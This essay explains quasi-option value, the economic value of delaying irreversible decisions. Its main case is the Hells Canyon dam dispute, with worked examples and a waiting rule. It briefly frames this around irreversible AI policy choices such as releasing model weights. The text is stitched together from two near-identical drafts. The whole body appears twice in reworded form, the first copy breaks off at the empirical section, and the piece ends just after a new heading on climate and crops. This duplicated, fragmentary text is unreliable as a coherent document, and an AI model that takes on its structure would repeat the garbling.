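# Irreversible choices in AI policy and the value of keeping options open

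## How the value of waiting was worked out for the Hells Canyon dam

Some decisions about artificial intelligence are hard to reverse. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can keep a copy and the company cannot recall them. Granting AI systems legal rights, or rebuilding a country's economy around them, may be impossible or very expensive to undo. Laws about AI can be hard to undo as well. In each case, some people can propose waiting, and others will answer that waiting has drawbacks. Whether it is worth waiting despite them depends on what people would learn in the meantime and whether they could still act on it.

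Economists worked out how to measure the value of waiting in the 1970s, for decisions about dams and roads. Their central idea, quasi-option value, is the expected gain from being able to use information that arrives while an irreversible act is postponed. An act is irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it costs enough to affect the original decision, so irreversibility is a matter of degree. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the idea in 1974, and Claude Henry published a closely related one the same year. Fisher came to the problem through a dispute over a dam on the Snake River, in the American Northwest.

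### The dispute and the figures

Hells Canyon is the deepest gorge in North America, and its narrow walls and heavy flow make it exceptionally good for generating electricity. In 1957, according to the economist Banzhaf's 2016 history of the episode, a consortium of four private utilities called Pacific Northwest Power proposed a dam at a site called High Mountain Sheep. The Washington Public Power Supply System soon wanted a licence for a rival project nearby. Only one could go ahead, so the Federal Power Commission, which licensed dams, had to choose between them.

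The Department of the Interior asked it to pick neither yet. In a letter of November 1960 the Secretary argued that a proposed treaty with Canada would bring the region enough power for some years, and that government biologists could use those years to find out whether salmon and steelhead trout could get past the proposed dams. That is already most of the argument for waiting. The Commission went ahead anyway. Its examiner recommended the private consortium in October 1962 and the Commission agreed in February 1964, while conceding that measures to protect the fish would probably work only in part. (Interior had by then changed its request and wanted a federal dam on the site.)

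In *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the licence back to the Commission. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in the Court's opinion that the Commission had assumed, without saying so, that the dam must be built, and built now. The Commission had made no finding that deferral would harm the public interest, and the question was "largely unexplored in this record". Douglas also pointed to what might be learned by waiting. Research on one reservoir had found that between roughly 10 and 55 percent of the young fish got out, depending on the year, and nuclear power was coming to the Columbia River basin.

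So the Commission had to start again, and in 1969 it heard from John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future. In a 1958 book with Otto Eckstein, he had compared rival dam plans for Hells Canyon but left out the scenery, which he treated as beyond economics. By 1967 he thought that was a mistake, because if people would feel poorer for the loss of a canyon, that loss is one of the dam's costs.

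The resulting calculation, in Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, rests on a difference in how the two kinds of benefit change over time. A dam is worth what it saves compared with the cheapest other source of power, in this case a thermal plant. But a dam's technology is fixed when it opens, while thermal plants wear out and better ones replace them. The cost of thermal power had fallen by about 4.5 percent a year over two decades, so the dam's advantage would shrink. Allowing for this reduced the dam's gross benefits by only 5 to 10 percent, but it halved the net benefit because the dam and the thermal plant were close competitors.

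The yearly benefit of preserving the canyon should grow over time, because demand for wilderness recreation was growing fast and nobody can make another canyon. If the benefit in the first year is b and it grows at a rate a, the benefit in year t is b(1 + a)^t, and discounting at a rate i divides that by (1 + i)^t. Growth therefore offsets discounting, whereas the decline in the dam's advantage adds to it.

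The economists could not value everything about the canyon, so they asked how large the first year's benefit from preservation would have to be for the canyon to match the dam. Their preferred case used a 9 percent discount rate. It assumed that visits would initially grow by 10 percent a year, that willingness to pay for a given number of visits would grow by 5 percent a year, and that the canyon would reach its capacity for visitors after 20 years. Each dollar of first-year benefit is then worth $172.35 in present value. The dam's present value was $13,809,000, so preservation would need a first-year benefit of $80,122 to match it.

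The economists compared that threshold with a measured figure. The fish and game departments of Oregon and Idaho, working with the Forest Service, had estimated the number of visitors, and the economists put a price on each day: $5 for fishing and other use of the riverside, $25 for hunting big game, and $10 for the rest. The total came to $895,000. A conventional study would have compared this with the dam's average annual benefit of $2.9 million and favored the dam by about three to one. With the growth and the decline included, the canyon's total was eleven times the threshold.

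The prices per day are informed guesses, since nobody had surveyed demand for the different activities. But the highest threshold across all the combinations of discount rate and growth that Krutilla and Cicchetti tabulated is $147,422, so the guesses could be six times too high and preserving the canyon would still be the better choice. The case for preservation depends more on the forecast that people would want the canyon more and more. If willingness to pay grows by 4 percent instead of 5, the threshold rises from $80,122 to $115,008. With no growth at all, a dollar a year for ever is worth only about $11 at a 9 percent discount rate, which puts the threshold near $1.24 million and makes the dam the better choice.

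Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, used the same figures and added a formal model of irreversibility. In the model, a planner chooses how much of an area to develop at each moment and can increase development but not reduce it. If the planner would soon want to undo some development, the optimal plan leaves it out, even when today's benefits would justify it. Where the value of development falls steadily relative to preservation, as they believed it did here, the optimal plan is to build immediately or not at all. They concluded that even the most profitable dam should not be built.

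Waiting has no value in their model because nobody in it learns anything. A year before the oil shock, they noted that a decision against the dam could be revised if circumstances changed, for example if the long decline in energy costs reversed, whereas a decision to build it could not. But they didn't estimate the value of that difference. Krutilla and Cicchetti listed option value among the losses they had not evaluated, and Fisher and colleagues presented their estimate for the canyon as a lower bound. The figures in the most famous case in the literature on quasi-option value therefore favored preserving the canyon without including any estimate of quasi-option value.

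Congress ended the dispute by prohibiting federal regulators from licensing the construction of any dam in the recreation area. The prohibition, in the U.S. Code section *Federal power and water resources projects*, has been in force since 31 December 1975. A later Congress could repeal it and build a dam, but no Congress could have restored the canyon after flooding it.

### What Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved

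*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) supplied the missing proof that learning changes the decision. It showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs can, in some important cases, reduce the net benefits of going ahead. In those cases, efficient policy will generally restrict the project to some extent.

Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, gives a compact version of their model. A planner has a tract of land and two periods, and any land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. The planner knows what development will yield and what preservation yields today, but has only probabilities for what preservation will yield later. A planner who will learn that later yield before the second period should demand a higher immediate return before developing than one who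 will not. The difference equals the chance that the news would make the planner wish to reverse the decision, times the loss from being unable to.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris with public forests in its way. Planners could spare the forest and still build the road later, but they could not get the forest back once they had felled it. Such studies usually replace every uncertain quantity with its expected value and treat it as certain. Henry proved that this shortcut leads planners to choose the irreversible option more often than they should, a bias he named the irreversibility effect.

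Both results hold because someone who learns before choosing can pick the best option for whatever they learn, and so does at least as well on average as someone who chooses first. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, derive the theorem from this fact, known as Jensen's inequality. They prove it for a choice between developing all of the land and none of it. Graham-Tomasi extends it to partial development with diminishing returns, showing that a planner who expects to learn develops no more in the first period than one who doesn't, and strictly less if there is any real chance of regretting the larger amount.

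Suppose a dam yields 10 in each of two periods, with no discounting. Left undammed, the canyon yields 5 in the first period. In the second, it yields 30 with probability 0.3, say because the river turns out to hold an irreplaceable salmon run, and 2 with probability 0.7.

| Plan | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Preserve for good | 5 | 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 2 = 10.4 | 15.4 |
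| Preserve now, choose again without news | 5 | the better of 10.4 and 10 | 15.4 |
| Preserve now, choose again after the news | 5 | 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 | 21 |

A conventional study compares only the first two rows and recommends the dam, since 20 is more than 15.4. The last row is higher than both because a planner who waits can keep the canyon if it proves to be worth 30, and build the dam if the canyon proves to be worth only 2.

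The result depends on uncertainty, irreversibility, and the chance to learn by waiting, the three conditions listed in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis. Without any one of them, the case for waiting in the example fails. If everybody knew that the canyon would yield 10.4 in the second period, there would be nothing to learn by waiting, and building the dam would be worth 20, against 15.4 for keeping the canyon. The same is true if the canyon's value is uncertain but nobody will learn it in time. And if the planner could remove the dam at no cost and get the canyon back intact, the best plan would be to build at once and remove the dam if the canyon turned out to be worth more, which has a 30% chance of happening. That plan yields 10 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 26.

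The case for waiting does not depend on disliking risk. The table uses plain averages, and with these numbers a planner who is indifferent between a sure 10 and an even chance of 0 or 20 should still wait. This is easy to miss because arguments for delay often sound like appeals to caution, and opponents reply that a bolder society would accept the gamble. Some of the confusion comes from the name. An older idea in environmental economics, also called option value, concerns attitudes to risk, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, notes that it can be positive or negative. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish their concept from it. Quasi-option value is never negative, because a planner can always ignore new information.

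### Quasi-option value, simple option value and real option value

Financial economists reached a similar idea in a different way. In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared a firm's chance to invest with a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price. A firm that builds a factory uses up its option, so the cost of the factory should include the option's value. For some years economists were unsure whether this was the same value that Arrow, Fisher and Henry had found, though Fisher argued that it was.

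Traeger (2013) shows in *What's the Option?* that it is not, building on a correction by Mensink and Requate (2005). Traeger's definitions are all differences between rows of a table like the one above.

Net present value is the gain from building now rather than never building, as if those were the only choices. In the example, it is 20 − 15.4 = 4.6.

Quasi-option value is the gain from learning for a planner who has already decided to wait. It equals the total with news minus the total for a planner who can also postpone but expects no news, which here is 21 − 15.4 = 5.6.

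Simple option value is what a planner gains from being free to build later even if no new information arrives. In the example it is zero. Based on present knowledge, the canyon's expected value of 10.4 in the second period exceeds the dam's 10, so a planner who learned nothing new would not build then.

Real option value is the net gain from being able to act now or later, compared with having to act now or never. The best plan with that freedom yields 21 and the best plan without it yields 20, so the real option value is 1.

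Traeger proves that a planner should act now only if net present value exceeds the sum of quasi-option value and simple option value. In the example, net present value is 4.6 and the sum is 5.6 + 0, so waiting is better by 1. The real option value leads to the same decision with a single number, because the planner should postpone whenever it is above zero. But a planner who sees only the 1 cannot tell whether a small gain from learning is set against a small cost or a large gain is nearly cancelled by a large one. The separate figures are more useful in policy arguments, since people usually disagree about only one of them.

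The gap between 5.6 and 1 also shows where Fisher's equivalence fails. He subtracted one maximum from another and cancelled the terms that appeared in both, which works if waiting is the better first move both with and without news. Here waiting is better only with news, so the terms do not cancel and the two measures differ. W. Michael Hanemann had already correctly interpreted quasi-option value as a conditional value of information. It is what the news is worth to someone who has not yet built the dam, and the news is worth nothing once the dam is built.

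Simple option value matters when a project already looks good enough to go ahead later. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with even odds, so its net present value is 1. If the investor waits one period, the costs and payoffs are multiplied by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, the option to invest later is worth 0.9 even without new information, and learning the payoff before investing adds 0.45. The total of 1.35 is more than the 1 from investing now, so the investor should wait. With a factor of 0.6, the two values are 0.6 and 0.3. The investor should then go ahead today, despite an even chance of losing the money, because delay loses more value than learning adds.

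### The waiting rule

These definitions require more detail than is available in most policy disputes, but the example reduces to a simpler comparison. By waiting, the planner gives up the difference between the dam and the canyon in the first period, so the cost of delay is c = 10 − 5 = 5. In return, the planner can respond to the news, which changes the decision with probability q = 0.3. When it does, the planner keeps a canyon worth 30 instead of a dam worth 10, avoiding a loss of L = 20. The expected gain is qL = 0.3 × 20 = 6. This exceeds c by 1, the same margin as before, so the planner should wait. (Both sides are 0.4 higher than in Traeger's comparison of 4.6 with 5.6, because his figures already account for the 0.4 by which the canyon is expected to beat the dam in the second period.) Graham-Tomasi derives this condition, c < qL, for the irreversible case.

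Few acts are perfectly irreversible, so the rule needs one more quantity, the reversal cost R: what it would cost to undo the act after learning that it was a mistake. Someone who builds and then gets bad news can either live with the loss L or pay R to put things right, and will choose whichever is cheaper. Building early therefore exposes the planner only to the smaller of the two. The waiting rule is then:

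wait if c < q × (the smaller of L and R).

Suppose that removing the dam and restoring the canyon costs 10. The right-hand side falls to 0.3 × 10 = 3, which is less than 5, so the planner should build now and accept a 30% chance of having to pay for the removal. In this example, waiting is better only if the reversal cost is above about 16.7. An argument that a step is "irreversible" is therefore incomplete without an estimate of what reversal would cost. Delay may be unnecessary if a step is fairly cheap to undo, but a very expensive reversal may justify as much delay as a step that could never be undone.

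On the conventional figures, which favored the dam, a year's delay cost about $2 million, because the dam was worth $2.9 million a year and the canyon $0.9 million. If there was one chance in ten that the fish studies would change the decision, a year's delay would pay if changing it avoided a loss of more than $20 million. At a 9 percent discount rate, that loss is equivalent to $1.8 million a year. The damage to the fish would also have had to cancel the dam's advantage of $2 million a year, so it would have had to reach about $3.8 million a year. The Commission valued the commercial catch of Columbia River salmon at $12 million a year, so the dam would have had to destroy just under a third of it.

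The biologists wanted time to find out whether one dam that far up the river system could do so much harm. The one-in-ten chance is invented, and the rule is usually hard to apply because q and L describe a discovery nobody has made yet. The cost of delay is easier to estimate, but Interior and the Commission still disagreed about it. Interior estimated that the region would have more than enough power until at least 1972, so an early dam would only add to a surplus, and a delay of a few years would cost much less than $2 million a year. The Commission thought the region would need the power by 1970 or 1971.

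The rule depends on two assumptions. The first is that acting looks right given what is known now. If acting already looks wrong, there is no decision to act that new information could change, and waiting needs no further justification. Hells Canyon is an example if one accepts the 1972 figures over the conventional ones, because on those figures the dam was not worth building even before quasi-option value was considered.

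The second assumption is that the information arrives even if nobody builds. Fisher and Hanemann call this very important, and their example shows why it suited the problems they had in mind. A deliberate search in a remote mountain range in Jalisco, Mexico, had found a wild perennial relative of corn, immune to several of the crop's major viral diseases. People would learn the plant's worth by studying it, while clearing the land could only have destroyed it. Using partly hypothetical numbers, Fisher and Hanemann gave preservation a one-in-four chance of producing any benefit and development a nine-in-ten chance. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion for development and less than $0.8 billion for preservation. Even so, the option to preserve was worth $328 million, so clearing the land would be justified only if it yielded that much more than preservation in the first period.

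People can learn about many technologies only by building or using them (learning by doing), so a planner who waits may learn little. The rule still applies, but q must then be the chance that waiting itself brings the decisive news, which can be close to zero even when the future is very uncertain.

### How large the value is in practice

Theory shows that quasi-option value is never negative, but not whether it is large enough to matter. Economists have made surprisingly few attempts to measure it; the OECD chapter found only a handful.

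In 2002, Bulte and colleagues studied the conversion of tropical forest to farmland in Costa Rica. They found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified keeping more of it, as the theory predicts. But the effect was small compared with that of ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and how quickly forest gains value as it becomes scarcer. Getting those wrong would be a bigger mistake than ignoring quasi-option value altogether. A 1996 study by Albers and colleagues supports the same conclusion, as does the Hells Canyon analysis, where the assumed growth in demand determined the result.

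A survey at Clear Lake in Iowa produced a much larger estimate. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked people what they would pay for cleaner water in the lake, and examined how much compensation they would need to commit now rather than wait a year and learn more about what the improvement was worth to them. This compensation, called the commitment cost, is closely related to quasi-option value. It came to more than 75 percent of the average amount people were willing to pay. The OECD calls the sample of 158 people rather small.

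I would not average the two findings, and there is no reason to think they conflict.

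## How the value of waiting was worked out for the Hells Canyon dam

Some decisions about artificial intelligence are hard to reverse. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can keep a copy, and the company cannot recall them. A government that grants AI systems legal rights, or a country that rebuilds its economy around them, may find the decision impossible or very expensive to reverse. Laws about AI can also be hard to undo. In each case, some people may propose waiting, and others will object that delay has drawbacks. Whether waiting is worthwhile despite those drawbacks depends on what people would learn in the meantime and whether they could still act on it.

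In the 1970s, economists worked out how to compare acting now with waiting, for decisions about dams and roads. Their central idea is quasi-option value, the expected gain from being able to use information that arrives while an irreversible act is postponed. An act counts as irreversible if nobody can undo it, or if undoing it costs enough to affect the first decision, so irreversibility is a matter of degree. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published the result in 1974, and Claude Henry published a closely related one the same year. Fisher became interested in the problem through a dispute over a dam on the Snake River, in the American Northwest.

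### The dispute and the figures

Hells Canyon is the deepest gorge in North America, and its narrow walls and heavy flow make it an exceptionally good place to generate electricity. According to the economist Banzhaf's 2016 history of the episode, a consortium of four private utilities called Pacific Northwest Power proposed a dam there in 1957, at a site called High Mountain Sheep. The Washington Public Power Supply System soon sought a licence for a rival project nearby. Only one of the two could be built, so the Federal Power Commission, which licensed dams, had to choose between them.

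The Department of the Interior asked it to pick neither yet. In a letter of November 1960 the Secretary argued that a proposed treaty with Canada would bring the region enough power for some years, and that government biologists could use those years to find out whether salmon and steelhead trout could get past the proposed dams. That is already most of the argument for waiting. The Commission went ahead anyway. Its examiner recommended the private consortium in October 1962 and the Commission agreed in February 1964, while conceding that measures to protect the fish would probably work only in part. (Interior had by then changed its request and wanted a federal dam on the site.)

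In *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the licence back to the Commission. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the Commission had implicitly assumed the dam must be built immediately. Nobody had found that deferral would harm the public interest, and the question was "largely unexplored in this record". Douglas also pointed to what people might learn by waiting. Research on one reservoir had found that roughly 10 to 55 percent of the young fish got out, depending on the year, and nuclear power was coming to the Columbia River basin.

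So the Commission had to start again, and in 1969 it heard from John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future. In a 1958 book with Otto Eckstein, Krutilla had compared rival dam plans for Hells Canyon but left the scenery out of the calculations, treating it as beyond economics. By 1967 he thought that was a mistake. If people would feel poorer for the loss of a canyon, he reasoned, that loss should count as a cost of the dam.

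The calculation in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon* (Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) rests on a difference in how the two kinds of benefit change over time. A dam is worth what it saves compared with the cheapest other source of power, in this case a thermal plant. But a dam's technology is fixed when it opens, while thermal plants wear out and better ones replace them. The cost of thermal power had fallen by about 4.5 percent a year over two decades, so the dam's advantage would shrink. Allowing for this reduced the dam's gross benefits by only 5 to 10 percent, but it halved the net benefit because the dam and the thermal plant were close competitors.

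The canyon's benefits, by contrast, should grow each year, because demand for wilderness recreation was rising fast and nobody can make a second canyon. If the benefit in the first year is b and it grows at a rate a, the benefit in year t is b(1 + a)^t, and discounting at a rate i divides that by (1 + i)^t. Growth in the canyon's benefits therefore offsets discounting, while the decline in the dam's advantage adds to it.

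The economists could not value everything about the canyon, so they calculated how large the first year's benefit from preservation would have to be for the canyon to match the dam in present value. Their preferred case used a 9 percent discount rate. It assumed that visits initially grew at 10 percent a year, that willingness to pay for a given number of visits grew at 5 percent a year, and that the canyon reached its visitor capacity after 20 years. Each dollar of first-year benefit was then worth $172.35 in present value. The dam's present value was $13,809,000, so preservation would have to provide $80,122 of benefit in the first year to match it.

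The economists compared that threshold with an estimate of the canyon's value to visitors. The fish and game departments of Oregon and Idaho, working with the Forest Service, had estimated the number of visitors, and the economists put a price on each day: $5 for fishing and other use of the riverside, $25 for hunting big game, and $10 for the rest. The total was $895,000. A conventional study would have compared this with the dam's average annual benefit of $2.9 million and favored the dam by about three to one. With the growth in the canyon's value and the decline in the dam's included, the $895,000 was eleven times the threshold.

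The prices per day are informed guesses, since nobody had surveyed demand for the different activities. Across all the combinations of discount rate and growth that Krutilla and Cicchetti tabulated, the highest threshold is $147,422, so the guesses could be six times too high without changing the result. The growth assumptions matter more, because the case for the canyon rested on a forecast that people would want it more and more. Lowering the growth in willingness to pay from 5 percent to 4 raises the threshold from $80,122 to $115,008. With no growth at all, a dollar a year for ever is worth only about $11 at a 9 percent discount rate, which puts the threshold near $1.24 million, and on these figures the dam is worth more than the preserved canyon.

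Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation*, used the same figures and added a formal model of irreversibility. In the model, a planner chooses how much of an area to develop at each moment but can never reverse development. The planner should forgo development that today's benefits would justify if the planner would soon want to undo it. If the value of development falls steadily relative to that of preservation, as they believed it did at Hells Canyon, the planner should build immediately or not at all. They concluded that even the most profitable dam should not be built.

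Their model gives waiting no value, because nobody in it learns anything. They noted that planners could revise a decision against the dam if circumstances changed, for example if the long decline in energy costs reversed. (The oil shock came the following year.) A decision to build the dam could not be revised in this way, but they did not estimate the value of that difference. Krutilla and Cicchetti listed option value among the losses they had not evaluated, and Fisher and colleagues presented their estimate for the canyon as a lower bound. The economists who developed the idea of quasi-option value from this dispute had therefore argued against the dam without estimating it.

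Congress ended the matter with a section of the U.S. Code, *Federal power and water resources projects*, which has barred federal regulators since 31 December 1975 from licensing the construction of any dam in the recreation area. A later Congress could repeal that section and build a dam, but none could have restored the canyon after flooding it.

### What Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved

Arrow and Fisher (1974) supplied the missing proof that learning changes the decision. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, they showed that uncertainty about a project's environmental costs will, in certain important cases, reduce the net benefits of going ahead, and that efficient policy will then generally restrict the project to some extent.

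Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, gives a compact version of the model. A planner has a tract of land and two periods, and any land developed in the first period stays developed in the second. The planner knows what development will yield and what preservation yields today, but has only probabilities for what preservation will yield later. A planner who will learn that later yield before the second period should demand a higher immediate return before developing than one who will not. The extra return equals the chance that the news would make the planner wish to reverse the decision, times the present value of the loss from being unable to.

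Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. Planners who spared the forest could still build the road later, but they could not undo felling it. Such studies usually replace every uncertain quantity with its expected value and treat that value as certain. Henry proved that this shortcut leads planners to choose the irreversible option more often than they should, a bias he named the irreversibility effect.

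Both results hold because a planner who learns before choosing can pick the best option in each case, so the average outcome is at least as good as that of any single option chosen in advance. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, derive the theorem from this fact, a case of Jensen's inequality, and prove it for a choice between developing all of the land and none of it. Graham-Tomasi extends it to partial development with diminishing returns, showing that a planner who expects to learn develops no more in the first period than one who does not, and strictly less if there is any real chance of regretting the larger amount.

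Suppose a dam yields 10 in each of two periods, with no discounting. If left undammed, the canyon yields 5 in the first period. In the second, it yields either 30, with probability 0.3, or 2, with probability 0.7. The higher value might arise because the river turns out to hold an irreplaceable salmon run.

| Plan | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
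| Preserve for good | 5 | 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 2 = 10.4 | 15.4 |
| Preserve now, choose again without news | 5 | the better of 10.4 and 10 | 15.4 |
| Preserve now, choose again after the news | 5 | 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 16 | 21 |

In a conventional study, which compares building the dam now with preserving the canyon for good, the dam comes out ahead, 20 to 15.4. Waiting to learn what the canyon is worth is better than either, because the planner can then keep the canyon if it proves to be worth 30 and build the dam if it proves to be worth only 2.

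The result depends on three conditions listed in *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis: uncertainty, irreversibility, and learning while waiting. Without any one of them, there is no case for waiting in the example. If everybody knew that the canyon would yield 10.4 in the second period, there would be nothing to learn by waiting, and the dam would win by 20 to 15.4. The same is true if the yield is uncertain but nothing will resolve the uncertainty in time. If the planner could remove the dam at no cost and get the canyon back intact, the best plan would be to build at once and remove the dam in the three cases out of ten where the canyon is worth more, which yields 10 + 0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 10 = 26.

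The case for waiting does not depend on disliking risk. The table uses plain averages, so if the numbers come out this way, even a planner who is indifferent between a sure 10 and an even chance of 0 or 20 should wait. This is easy to miss because arguments for delay often sound like appeals to caution, and opponents reply that a bolder society would accept the gamble. Some of the confusion also comes from the name. An older idea in environmental economics, also called option value, does concern people's attitude to risk, and Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, notes that it can be positive or negative. Arrow and Fisher added "quasi" to distinguish their concept from it. Quasi-option value is never negative, because a planner can always ignore new information.

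### Quasi-option value, simple option value and real option value

Financial economists reached a similar idea in a different way. In a 1994 book, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared a firm's chance to invest with a call option, the right to buy a share at a set price. A firm that builds a factory uses up its option, so the option's value should be counted as part of the factory's cost. Economists were unsure for some years whether this was the same value that Arrow, Fisher and Henry had found, though Fisher argued that it was.

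Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that it is not, building on a 2005 correction by Mensink and Requate. Each quantity Traeger defines is a difference between totals like those in the table.

Net present value is the gain from building now rather than never, as if those were the only choices. In the example, it is 20 − 15.4 = 4.6.

Quasi-option value is the gain from learning for a planner who has already decided to wait. It equals the total with news minus the total for a planner who can also postpone but expects no news, which here is 21 − 15.4 = 5.6.

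Simple option value is what a planner gains from being free to build later even if no news comes. It is zero in the example because, on present knowledge, the canyon's average of 10.4 in the second period exceeds the dam's 10, so a planner without news would not build then.

Real option value is the net gain from being free to act now or later, rather than having to act now or never. The best plan yields 21 with that freedom and 20 without it, so the real option value is 1.

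Traeger proves that a planner should act now only if net present value exceeds the sum of quasi-option value and simple option value. In the example, net present value is 4.6 and the sum is 5.6 + 0, so waiting is better by 1. The real option value leads to the same decision with a single number, because the planner should postpone whenever it is above zero. But a planner who sees only the 1 cannot tell whether it is a small gain from learning minus a small loss, or a large gain minus a loss almost as large. The separate figures are more useful in policy arguments, since people often disagree about only one of them.

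The gap between 5.6 and 1 also shows where Fisher's equivalence fails. He subtracted one maximum from another and cancelled the terms that appeared in both. That works if waiting is the better first move both with and without news. Here waiting is better only with news, so the terms do not cancel and the two measures differ. W. Michael Hanemann had already correctly interpreted quasi-option value as a conditional value of information. It is the value of the news to someone who has not yet built, since the news is worth nothing after building.

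Simple option value matters when a project looks good enough to go ahead later anyway. In one of Traeger's examples, an investment costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with even odds, so its net present value is 1. Waiting one period multiplies its costs and payoffs by a discount factor. With a factor of 0.9, the simple option value, which is the value of being able to invest later without learning anything more, is 0.9. Learning the payoff before investing adds 0.45. The total is more than 1, so the investor should wait. A more impatient investor, with a factor of 0.6, would get only 0.6 and 0.3 from waiting, and should invest today despite a 50% chance of losing the money.

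### The waiting rule

Few policy disputes supply the detail that these definitions need, but the example can be reduced to a simpler comparison. By waiting, the planner gives up the difference between the dam and the canyon in the first period, 10 − 5 = 5, which is the cost of delay, c. In return, there is a probability q = 0.3 that the news changes the decision. The planner then keeps a canyon worth 30 instead of a dam worth 10, and so avoids a loss L of 20. The expected gain from waiting is q × L = 0.3 × 20 = 6. Since 5 is less than 6, the planner should wait, and the margin is 1, as before. (Both sides are 0.4 higher than in Traeger's comparison of 4.6 with 5.6, because his figures already account for the 0.4 by which the canyon's average yield in the second period exceeds the dam's.) Graham-Tomasi derives the same condition for waiting, c < q × L, in the irreversible case.

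Few acts are perfectly irreversible, so the rule needs one more quantity, the reversal cost R: what it would cost to undo the act after learning that it was a mistake. Someone who builds and then gets bad news can either live with the loss L or pay R to put things right, and will choose whichever is cheaper. Building early therefore exposes the planner only to the smaller of the two. The waiting rule is then:

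wait if c < q × (the smaller of L and R).

If removing the dam and restoring the canyon costs 10, the right-hand side falls to 0.3 × 10 = 3. That is less than 5, so the planner should build now and accept a 30% chance of having to pay that cost later. In this example, waiting is better only if the reversal cost is above about 16.7. An argument that a step is "irreversible" is therefore incomplete without an estimate of what reversal would cost. A step that would be very expensive to undo may call for the same delay as one that could never be undone, but no delay may be needed if undoing it would be fairly cheap.

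On the conventional figures, which favored the dam, a year's delay cost about $2 million, which was the dam's $2.9 million less the canyon's $0.9 million. With a one in ten chance that the fish studies would change the decision, the delay would have paid if changing it avoided a loss of more than $20 million. At a 9 percent discount rate, that loss is equivalent to $1.8 million a year. The dam was already ahead by $2 million a year, so the damage to the fish would have had to reach about $3.8 million a year. That is just under a third of the $12 million a year at which the Commission valued the commercial catch of Columbia River salmon.

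The biologists wanted time to find out whether one dam, that far up the river system, could do so much harm. The one-in-ten chance is invented, because q and L describe a discovery nobody has made yet, which is the usual difficulty with the rule. The cost of delay is easier to estimate, but it was still in dispute. Interior estimated that the region would have enough power until at least 1972, so an early dam would only add to a surplus. On that view, a few years' delay would cost much less than $2 million a year. The Commission thought the region would need the power by 1970 or 1971.

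The rule depends on two assumptions. The first is that acting looks right on present knowledge. If acting already looks wrong, there is no decision to act that new information could change, and no theory of waiting is needed to justify holding off. Hells Canyon is an example if one accepts the 1972 figures over the conventional ones, because on those figures the dam was not worth building even before quasi-option value was considered.

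The rule also assumes that people can learn more about the future benefits without having to build anything. Fisher and Hanemann call this assumption very important, and it suited the problems they had in mind. In their example, a deliberate search in a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco had found a wild perennial relative of corn that was immune to several of the crop's major viral diseases. People could learn the plant's worth by studying it, while clearing the land could only have destroyed it. Using partly hypothetical numbers, Fisher and Hanemann gave preservation one chance in four of producing any benefit and development nine chances in ten. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion for development and less than $0.8 billion for preservation. Even so, the option to preserve was worth $328 million, and clearing the land made sense only if its first-period benefits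 exceeded those of preservation by at least that much.

With many technologies, the information comes only from building or using them (learning by doing), so a planner who waits may learn little. The rule still applies, but q has to be the chance that the planner will get the decisive information by waiting, which can be close to zero even when the future is very uncertain.

### How large the value is in practice

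Quasi-option value is never below zero, but it could still always be too small to matter. Economists have made surprisingly few attempts to measure it, and the OECD chapter found only a handful.

Bulte and colleagues (2002) studied the conversion of tropical forest to farmland in Costa Rica. They found that uncertainty about the forest's value justified keeping more of it, as the theory predicts. But this effect, the quasi-option value, was small compared with the effect of more ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world and how quickly forest gains value as it becomes scarcer. Similarly, the assumed growth in demand determined the result for Hells Canyon.

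A survey about Clear Lake in Iowa produced a much larger estimate. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) asked people what they would pay for cleaner water in the lake. They also examined how much compensation people would need to commit now instead of waiting a year and learning more about what the improvement was worth to them. This commitment cost, which is closely related to quasi-option value, was more than 75 percent of the average amount people were willing to pay. The OECD calls the sample of 158 people rather small.

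The two findings need not conflict. Bulte and colleagues estimated what information about forests is worth to a planner, whereas Corrigan and colleagues inferred from survey answers how much people valued a year to think about a purchase. The lake study also shows that quasi-option value does not always favor conservation. At Clear Lake, people hesitated to commit to paying for the clean-up, so the value of waiting counted against the environmental measure.

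## Climate policy and genetically modified crops, where waiting is irreversible too

The 1974 result favors whichever choice is easier to undo. That meant leaving the river alone at Hells Canyon but delaying the clean-up at Clear Lake.

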